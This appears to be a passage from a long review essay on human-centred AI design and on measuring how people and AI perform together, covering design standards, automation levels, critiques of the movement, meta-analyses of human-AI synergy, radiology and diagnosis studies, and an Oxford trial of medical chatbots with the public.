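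Kulveit and colleagues similarly want far more tests of people and AI working together, but they also want to keep tests of AI alone, which in their view answer a different question. A self-driving car, for example, needs thorough testing by itself. It will then share the road with human drivers, while operators monitor the fleet and regulators set the rules.

It isn't always obvious what has the disposition. One agent working for an hour might have made no progress on Navier–Stokes. The solution came from thousands of agents, with a great deal of computing power and some way of combining their work, so the ability may belong to that whole arrangement and not to the model. Someone who holds the property view can accept this, because the arrangement is still a machine. But if engineers were steering the agents, the ability would belong partly to the engineers. A useful claim about capability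 therefore has to specify the number of agents, their tools and time, and what people did while the agents worked.

The conditions also need stating. "Soluble" usually means soluble in water, but "good at medicine" has no such default. A chatbot may do well with a doctor's full write-up and badly with a parent's partial one. On the middle position, both are facts about the chatbot, but the second depends on a parent, so it can be measured only with real parents or a convincing substitute. Guest would have to accept that the exam measures something, and the exam's defenders would have to admit that it may not measure what the parent needs.

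## How human-centred systems are designed, and what critics say of the method

If a machine's usefulness depends on who uses it, designers have to study its users as well as the machine. The usual method is human-centred design. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for it, ISO 9241-210, in 2010 and revised it in 2019.

### The design cycle

A team that follows the standard goes through four activities. For a railway ticket machine, they might look like this:

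1. Understand the context of use. The team watches passengers at stations and finds that many are in a hurry and some can't read the local language.
2. Specify what users need, in a form that someone can check. For example, a first-time visitor should be able to buy the right ticket within two minutes.
3. Produce designs, starting with paper sketches and ending with a working machine.
4. Evaluate the designs by asking passengers to buy tickets and comparing the results with the requirements.

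If passengers fail, the team returns to whichever activity went wrong. The team may only need to redraw a screen, or it may discover that it misunderstood what passengers wanted. It repeats the cycle until the design meets the requirements.

The ticket machine responds the same way whenever someone presses the same buttons, so a test in March is still a good guide in June. An AI system may be less predictable. Xu points out that its outputs are probabilistic, its behaviour may change as it learns, and it can act without being told to.

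Because a chatbot can give different replies to the same question, a team has to collect many replies before approving it and decide what failure rate it will accept. If the system learns or its supplier updates it, the team has to keep evaluating it after release. User testing may also have to start sooner. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) recommends repeated design and testing with users during data collection and training, to avoid biased output.

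A system that acts by itself also needs a way for people to stop it. The definition of a human-centred agent in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) requires that the agent be able to detect that people want to interrupt an action, whether or not the action has started.

### Control and automation as two dimensions

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer ignores the person. Engineers use a similar scale of six levels for self-driving cars, and on both scales more automation means less human control.

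Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off. He treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions, so a device can be high or low on each. Four of his examples fall into different corners:

| Device | Human control | Automation | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | high | low | every note |
| Airbag | low | high | nothing during the crash |
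| Phone camera | high | high | the framing, the moment and, if they wish, the focus |
| Mousetrap | low | low | where to put it |

The camera supports Ben Shneiderman's claim that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control. It adjusts the aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer chooses the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can refocus by tapping the person's face.

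But the camera and the photographer mostly make different decisions. The old scale still works for any single decision, such as where to focus, because either the camera sets the focus or the photographer overrides it. Shneiderman's two dimensions describe a whole device, with its many decisions. They give designers good advice, which is to find the decisions people care about and automate the rest. They help less when a person and a machine would have to make the same decision in the same second, such as whether to brake.

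Shneiderman also presents the lift as a device with high automation and high control, although a passenger only chooses a floor. A passenger in a self-driving taxi chooses an address, which seems like at least as much control, yet he rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as having too little. Lifts are safer, because they run in a closed shaft and have several backup systems, but this does not give the passenger more control. Other people also apply the dimensions differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) rates a word processor with a spell-checker as low on control, while Shneiderman uses spell-checking as an example of a task that preserves it. He acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of both dimensions.

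Shneiderman's most detailed example, a device that gives hospital patients pain relief, raises the question of whose control matters. The first design is a simple drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine. In the second, the patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for six to ten minutes. The third uses body sensors to choose the doses, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. Shneiderman prefers a fourth, in which the patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices. This may well be the safest design, but the patient has less say over the dose than in the second design, and much of the added human control belongs to the hospital.

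Xu describes people and AI as a joint cognitive system, in which each side perceives the situation, makes sense of it and predicts what will happen next. In a car, the software might detect that the driver is looking away, and a display might show the driver which pedestrians the software has detected. This adds the information that the person and the machine have about each other, which both kinds of scale leave out. Shneiderman objects to treating computers as teammates and wants responsibility to stay clearly with people. Xu accepts the concern, which is one reason he insists on human leadership, though a person with authority over a machine may still be unable to exercise it.

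### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, describes how designers automate a plant partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An operator who has to take over also needs manual skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the plant, which someone who has just stepped in has not had time to build. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so an operator who has had less practice needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

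Simulators and regular manual work can help operators prepare, though they can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Preparation can also fail because operators aren't told about a system. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and Shneiderman notes that the manual did not mention MCAS, an automatic flight-control system that relied on one sensor, and that pilots had not been trained to override it.

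### Control over agents that work for hours

AI agents make supervision harder because there can be so many of them. Watching each of the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for one minute every hour would have taken about 167 people working without a break, and a minute would hardly have been enough to follow the mathematics.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem. It gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman is more permissive, because airbags and pacemakers also work this way and make people safer. But an agent with access to a company's email and bank account could do thousands of things, unlike an airbag, which does one well-tested thing.

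People cannot realistically control agents like these by approving every step. They can still set the goal and the budget, decide which systems the agents may enter, and have the agents pause before anything irreversible, such as paying a supplier or deleting records. Shneiderman's design principles include incremental and reversible actions. He also observes that after trading algorithms caused sudden crashes, market managers with adequate logs could often repair the damage. Xu wants to keep the organisation and society "in the loop" as well as the individual user. This suits large teams of agents, since one user would see only a small part of their work.

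A company could test its control over AI agents by rehearsing a failure. It would plant a fault and time how long people take to notice it, stop the agents and undo their changes. If the agents can do serious harm in ten minutes and people need an hour to notice, control is low, even if company policy gives a manager the final decision.

### Drafting letters in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants AI to draft replies to claimants. The design team starts by watching caseworkers, but it also has to study people who will never use the software. Claimants have the most to lose from a bad letter, appeals staff deal with the mistakes, and advisers at local charities often explain the letters to people who can't follow them. The team may find that caseworkers spend more time looking for the right rule than typing, and that claimants mostly want to know when they will be paid.

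Each draft must therefore show the rule it relies on, give the payment date and state the deadline for an appeal. Caseworkers still decide whether someone qualifies, how much they receive and whether to stop a payment, and the software never sends anything.

In the first design, the software reads the claimant's letter and proposes a complete reply, including a decision. In trials, caseworkers might tend to accept whatever decision is on the screen. In the next version, the caseworker records a decision and the reasons for it before the draft appears. This looks like Shneiderman's ideal, with high human control over the decision and high automation of the wording.

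Cooley would probably have distrusted even this division, as he distrusted splitting routine work from creative work. A caseworker who has to explain a refusal in writing may realise halfway through that the refusal is wrong. The team could therefore randomly choose some letters for caseworkers to write themselves, which would also keep them in practice.

The team then has to measure the letters caseworkers send, not just the drafts. It can plant mistakes in some drafts, count how many the caseworkers catch, and remove the rest before the letters go out. The table uses invented figures for an office that sends 5,000 letters a week.

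| | Drafts with a serious error | Errors caught | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | no AI drafts | not applicable | 100 |
| With AI, first month | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| With AI, sixth month | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The software made the same number of errors in the sixth month as in the first, but the caseworkers had come to trust it, and the office was now sending more wrong letters than before it bought the software. A one-month trial would have missed this. With these figures, the software makes letters more accurate only if caseworkers catch more than half its errors.

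Before the trial, the team should write down which results would stop the release, so that a manager with a deadline can't relax them later. These might include a catch rate below half, a single wrong appeal deadline reaching a claimant, clearly more errors for people writing in a second language, or caseworkers who can no longer handle a day's urgent letters with the software switched off. The team should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the government changes the rules.

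### Critics of the "human" in human-centred AI

The office could do all this and still understand its claimants poorly. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan draws on Foucault to examine 20 texts on human-centred AI. Foucault argued that "the human", as an object of scientific study and classification, is a fairly recent invention. Ryan adds that people have often used definitions of the human to exclude others. He worries that if the person augmented by AI becomes the model human in human-centred AI, people who can't or won't use AI will be valued less.

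This criticism applies more to the movement's manifestos than to its methods, because a design team can find out whether claimants understand a letter without a theory of human nature. Ryan also complains, correctly, that nobody calls their own approach "machine-centred", but Cooley's machinists still lost their part in the work.

He finds a contradiction in the idea that more human control will reduce bias, because biased data and designs come from humans. But people can catch each other's errors, as programmers do when they find bugs in other programmers' code. More human control can help if the people checking know something the designers didn't, as a charity adviser might, but it will do little if they share the designers' assumptions.

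Ryan is more persuasive about classification. He thinks many harms come from sorting people into categories, and closer supervision leaves those categories in place. For example, the benefits office might write an excellent letter to a woman whom the rules wrongly treat as living with a partner. The design team can report the problem but can't change the law.

In 2024 Braun and Meacham published *A plea for inhuman centred AI*, which draws on another French philosopher, Jean-François Lyotard. Despite the title, they want a broader picture of the human, with room for vulnerability and novelty. They connect this to epistemic injustice, or wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by disbelieving them because they are poor. Shneiderman's ideal user seeks mastery and control, whereas a claimant about to lose her home may mainly want someone to believe her. Good research into the context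 of use could reveal this, but to act on it the team would need to include being believed in its requirements, and that is much harder to measure than whether a date is correct.

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that the movement's prominent texts treat the human as, among other things, universal and individual. It draws instead on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political. This criticism seems easy for methodical designers to overlook, because they usually test one user at a time. Claimants might agree that every letter is clear and still want to campaign together against the rules behind it. The Lucas workers had that kind of aim, which a usability test does not cover. Designers can give claimants' groups a vote on what the office builds, but only if the office is willing to share power.

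Kubes (2025), in *Dismantling Human-Centred AI*, rejects the movement's claim to speak for everyone. She calls its assumptions about knowledge Eurocentric and its design androcentric (centred on men), and says efficiency and market value drive it. She proposes a Feminist AI Framework in its place. Elsewhere she describes human-centred AI as largely reactive because it responds to harms without dealing with their structural causes.

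The best defence of the method is that its design cycle can include anyone. If a team has tested its software only on men in Berlin, the method gives the team a reason to test more widely. But somebody still chooses whom to recruit and which complaints to act on, so Kubes is right that following the method doesn't make a team neutral. Her claim about market motives fits companies better than it fits the trade unionists who helped start the movement.

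### Animals, the environment and marketing

Kubes also objects that human-centred AI is anthropocentric and shifts its ecological harms onto marginalised communities and non-human life. Ryan asks whether anything should become more human-centred, given the harm people have done to the climate and other species.

These critics' objection applies to the definition that Serafini and colleagues propose, which requires an agent's actions to be directly relevant to the humans around it. In their example, a household robot's recharging matters because it may drain the home's battery and stop someone cooking dinner. On a dairy farm, a human-centred milking system would serve the farmer, and its designers would consider the cows' suffering only if the farmer cared about it or the law required it.

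However, people can keep control of AI without assuming that only people matter. The farm's designers could set requirements for the cows' health and for electricity and water use, and measure all three, while the farmer remained in charge. *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026) takes a similar middle course, keeping a human-centred ethics without taking "the human" for granted. *Feminist and Ecofeminist Perspectives on AI* describes a more radical alternative of smaller, repairable systems that communities run themselves. This would rule out many of today's largest models, whereas better design requirements alone would not.

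Ryan's last charge is that the label lets technology companies appear ethical while demanding very little of them, which he calls "human-washing". Shneiderman, who supports the movement, gives some reason to take the charge seriously. He questioned IBM's design guidance for encouraging designers to build a strong emotional attachment between users and the product. Such an attachment could do more for a company's sales than for its customers' independence.

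A company can answer the charge by publishing its requirements, its test results and the findings that would make it withdraw a product. The benefits office could ask for all three before signing a contract. A supplier that can't name any result that would stop a release is probably using "human-centred" as an advertising term.

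## Measuring success by how people and AI perform together

A supplier that promises to withdraw a product if it fails its users needs a way to measure how well people do with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two measures:

- human augmentation = joint score − human score
- human–AI synergy = joint score − the higher of the human score and the AI score

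Success can be measured by comparing the score a person and an AI system achieve together with the score each achieves alone. Augmentation is positive when the pair outperforms the person alone, and synergy is positive only if the pair also outperforms the AI alone. If synergy is negative, a hospital concerned only with correct answers would do better to use whichever of the two performs better alone.

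### Fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from an earlier set of experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they classified pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both. People working with the AI saw its prediction for each case, and some also saw how accurate it was on cases of that type.

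| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Augmentation (points) | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69 − 55 = +14 | 69 − 73 = −4 |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 90 − 81 = +9 | 90 − 81 = +9 |

The AI helped people more with the reviews than with the birds, so the review system looks better on augmentation. But a website that wanted to remove fake reviews should have used the AI alone.

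The pair performs differently from the AI alone because people correct some of the AI's wrong answers and change some of its right answers to wrong ones. They spoiled four more answers than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds. Someone who spots fake reviews only slightly better than chance has little basis for deciding whether the AI is wrong.

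The AI scored 73% on both tasks, so nobody could have predicted from its score which pair would do well. This supports the view that usefulness depends on the user. But calculating synergy requires the AI's own score, which comes from a model-only test, so rejecting benchmarks altogether, as Guest advises, would make synergy impossible to calculate.

Augmentation here also covers only performance with the tool, a narrower meaning than in most writing on human-centred AI. The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot showed augmentation during practice but then did worse in the exam.

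### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the results needed a common scale. They used Hedges' g:

g = c × (average joint score − average baseline score) / standard deviation

The effect size g is the average score of people working with AI minus a baseline score, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by a factor c. The baseline is the human-alone score when measuring augmentation, and the higher of the human-alone and AI-alone scores when measuring synergy. The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary within the groups. The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences. For example, suppose people average 70 with AI and 60 without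 it, and the standard deviation is 20. The difference is half a standard deviation, and with 20 people in each group the correction reduces g to 0.49.

| Results included | Measure | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | synergy | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI alone | synergy | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | synergy | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
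| Decision tasks | synergy | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | synergy | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The 0.64 estimate may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers had published favourable augmentation results more readily than unfavourable ones. They found no such signs for synergy.

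People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The difference in results between the two is statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be zero.

Whether the person or the AI performed better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the bird and hotel review results, but simple arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If the person is already better than the AI, a few good suggestions are enough for the pair to outperform either alone, but if the person is much worse, the same suggestions must first close the whole gap.

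The figure of −0.23 is not an estimate for today's models, because the search for studies ended seven months after ChatGPT's release and about 85% of the results concern choices among set options. If the pattern behind it has lasted, as it may well have, average synergy on the same tasks is probably lower now, because AI alone has become better than people at more of them. But a current model can answer questions about its advice, which few of the systems in these experiments could do.

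### A chance to learn when the AI is wrong

In their reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn to work well with AI. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies had any condition with such feedback.

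Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both estimates are uncertain. The 95% credible intervals run from −0.28 to 0.34 with feedback and from −0.37 to 0.00 without it. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger where the AI explained its predictions. In those studies, synergy was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

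A plausible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the AI calls a hotel review fake because the review gives few details about the room. Someone who learns whether 20 such reviews were fake can work out whether missing details are a good sign of a fake. Without that information, they can only judge whether the reason sounds sensible.

This evidence is only suggestive. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies that offered feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 24 results combine feedback with explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their claim that the older experiments do not show how well people could do after learning to work with an AI system is better supported.

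Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A benefits office that wrongly refuses someone finds out only if that person appeals. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never hear what happened to patients who went to another hospital.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

The best explanation of why human-AI pairs fall short comes from an experiment that varied which information professional radiologists could see (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

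In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says that more than 225 radiologists took part in the study and that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. Most of them could therefore have improved by copying it. Their assessments did move towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when those predictions were confident, especially when the AI gave a confident prediction that a patient did not have the condition, and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain.

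Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is neglect of the AI's signal, meaning that radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. The second is double counting, meaning that they treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

An invented case shows how both mistakes work. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a hazy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. What should happen next depends on what the AI has used:

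- The AI has used only the same patch, and also gives 31%. Its prediction adds nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 31%. A radiologist who double counts multiplies the odds by four again, gets 16 to 9 and believes the chance is 64%.
- The AI has found separate evidence that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia. The odds should rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. A radiologist who treats that evidence as only three times as common gets 12 to 9 and stops at 57%.

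Double counting does the most harm when the AI is unsure, because its prediction then adds little new information to offset the error. The two mistakes have opposite effects in this example, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct one but worsen the other.

In a study of fact-checkers, Moehring and his colleagues found that people sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. This was mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right but undervalued the AI's.

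Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or training AI to focus on what people don't already see. A hospital that took the second approach might choose a model that scores lower on its own. *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, also argues that a slightly weaker model can produce a stronger team if its information is independent of the person's. A benchmark that tested each model alone would then favour the one that produces the weaker team.

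Both studies tested AI that classifies cases and gives a probability. Moehring warns that generative AI is harder to study this way, because researchers have no comparable standard for the best use of its answers.

### When a careful reviewer lowers accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. This is awkward for supporters of human-centred AI, who usually recommend this kind of assistance.

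The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of an AI system's answers, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones. The table uses invented figures to show the same reviewer working with three systems.

| AI's correct answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 135 | 15 | 850 |
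| 900 | 50 | 18 | 932 |
| 980 | 10 | 20 | 970 |

The reviewer adds 120 correct answers in the first row and loses ten in the last, despite being equally careful in both. At these rates, review lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong in fewer than about 4% of cases. Real reviewers might overrule a better system less often and so change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but they might also catch fewer of its mistakes.

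Catching mistakes also becomes duller as the AI gets more accurate. If a check takes five minutes and the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, a reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the reviewer finds one about every 83 hours. Gérard Cachon, an operations economist at the Wharton School, argues that employers then have to pay workers more and more to check carefully, because workers can see that they will probably find nothing.

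Medicine may be approaching this point for some kinds of diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays five doctors. Among other things, these doctors rank the possible illnesses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis and object to wasteful spending.

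The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system or a physician then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second language model with the full case file revealed only what they requested. If they ordered a test the real patient never had, this model made up a plausible result so that they couldn't infer from a blank reply that they were on the wrong track. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

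MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to medicine because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send its strangest cases to specialists. The cases were also simulated. In The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI criticises multiple-choice tests because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". But in the version that Nori and colleagues describe, the answers from the simulated patient's file came in clear clinical language,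 which can't be expected of a frightened parent.

AI has also done well at diagnosing patients from real emergency records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI model cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors.

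The reported MAI-DxO scores are all for the system or physicians working alone, so they don't show whether a physician using the system would do better or worse than the system alone. The hotel reviews suggest worse, because the physicians scored so far below the system. But checking a diagnosis can be much easier than thinking of it. A generalist who would never have considered a rare infection can still order the test that confirms it. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel, may not settle the question, because it will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. Adding a group of physicians who use the system would provide the missing score.

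### Giving people and AI different parts of the work

In most of the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI and the person each made the whole decision. The researchers suggest giving each the part of the task it does better. This idea remains almost untested, because only three of the 106 experiments had fixed such a division in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

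Dividing the work between AI and people resembles Shneiderman's camera, which focuses while the photographer chooses the picture. In a hospital, the AI might report on the X-rays it is confident about, while radiologists take the uncertain ones and those where they have information the AI lacks. Moehring favours automating confident cases in this way. People would keep a real part in the work but would no longer see every patient's X-ray. Someone would also have to check regularly that the AI's confidence is justified.

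### Reasons for keeping people involved besides accuracy

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In such cases a hospital could reasonably accept negative synergy, but it should know what benefit it gets in return. Some of the usual reasons for accepting negative synergy are much easier to test than others.

Catching rare failures is the easiest to express in numbers. The reviewer in the last row of the table raised the number of errors from 20 to 30. Suppose two of the AI's 20 errors would have been disastrous, but only one of the 30 is. If a disaster counts as 100 ordinary errors, the AI alone scores 18 + 200 = 218 and the reviewed system scores 29 + 100 = 129, where lower is better. Review would therefore make the system less accurate but safer. Researchers can measure the errors, but the figure of 100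 is a judgement about how bad a disaster is.

Very rare failures need a different kind of test. In a trial of 1,000 cases, the difference between one disaster and two could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would have to plant dangerous errors, like those in the benefits office's drafts.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the same reasoning to laboratory hazards, with AI checking for hazards alongside a researcher. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, only 6% of hazards get past both (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). This assumes that their mistakes are independent and that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the AI also misses everything the researcher misses, the pair still misses 20%. Radpour recognises that shared errors are the main danger, but expects an AI adviser's mistakes to be largely unrelated to human lapses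 of attention. The radiology experiment is a reason to measure how much the errors overlap first, since two readers of the same X-ray share much of their evidence.

Testing doctors without AI can also measure their skill. Maintaining that skill is a good reason for regular practice, but a weaker reason to give doctors the final say over every patient, because they can practise on old cases.

Accountability is only partly measurable. A hospital can record how long a doctor spends on each case, what information she has, and how many planted errors she finds. If she approves 200 diagnoses a day at 20 seconds each, her signature gives the hospital someone to blame but does very little to protect patients. But no measurement can establish who should answer for a mistake. The hospital could take responsibility for the system it chose, as it does for the machines that analyse blood. Accountability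 therefore requires a person or institution with the power to put things right, but not necessarily a doctor in every decision. Some laws require human oversight regardless.

Consent is harder still. Researchers can ask patients whether they want a doctor involved and test whether they have understood the choice. Some would want a doctor even if that made the diagnosis somewhat less accurate, perhaps because they want to discuss what it means for their lives. Others might ask for the AI alone if they were told that it scored 83% and physicians 36%. Neither group could make an informed choice from those two figures, because most patients would be offered a doctor who uses the AI, and researchers need to measure that combination separately.

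## Whether tests of a model alone predict what happens with users

A patient using a chatbot at home has no doctor to check its advice, so what matters is how well the two do together. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. The models did well alone, but people who used them chose the right course of action no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

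### From 95% to 34% in the Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that people might face at home, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, because real patients have to work out which details matter.

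Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action for each and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The conditions answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

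The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first stage to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third. The control group, which did not use a chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

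The gap was smaller for the course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average and their users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. This is probably the fairer comparison, because any match counted when people named conditions. A longer list was therefore more likely to succeed, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Knowing whether to go to hospital also matters more to a worried parent than knowing what the illness is called, and even the models alone were not very good at judging that.

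### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Several users also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer.

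The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

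Users often did not use good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users finally named, 38.7% were on it, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back information so as to test the model's suggestions against it later. Thirty conversations are enough to identify kinds of failure, but too few to show how common each kind is.

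### Exam questions and simulated patients

Two tests without human users would not have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across the 30 pairings of model and scenario, exam scores and users' scores were largely unrelated.

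This is good evidence that exam scores don't predict which medical problems users will get wrong. It is weaker evidence about choosing between models, which is mostly what a hospital would use a benchmark for, because the trial included only three. Some comparisons also relied on very few questions. Only six were about tinnitus, so one more right answer would have raised a model's score by 17 percentage points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship.

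For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to play someone with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language, consult one of the three models and answer the same questions. In 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

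The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about two or three points higher at choosing what to do, and no higher at naming a condition.

### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford trial ended in October 2024, and the three models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Participants were paid £2.25 to respond to imaginary illnesses, so they may have taken less care than real patients would, although fear could make real patients worse judges. The scenarios covered common conditions, and people might need more help with rare ones.

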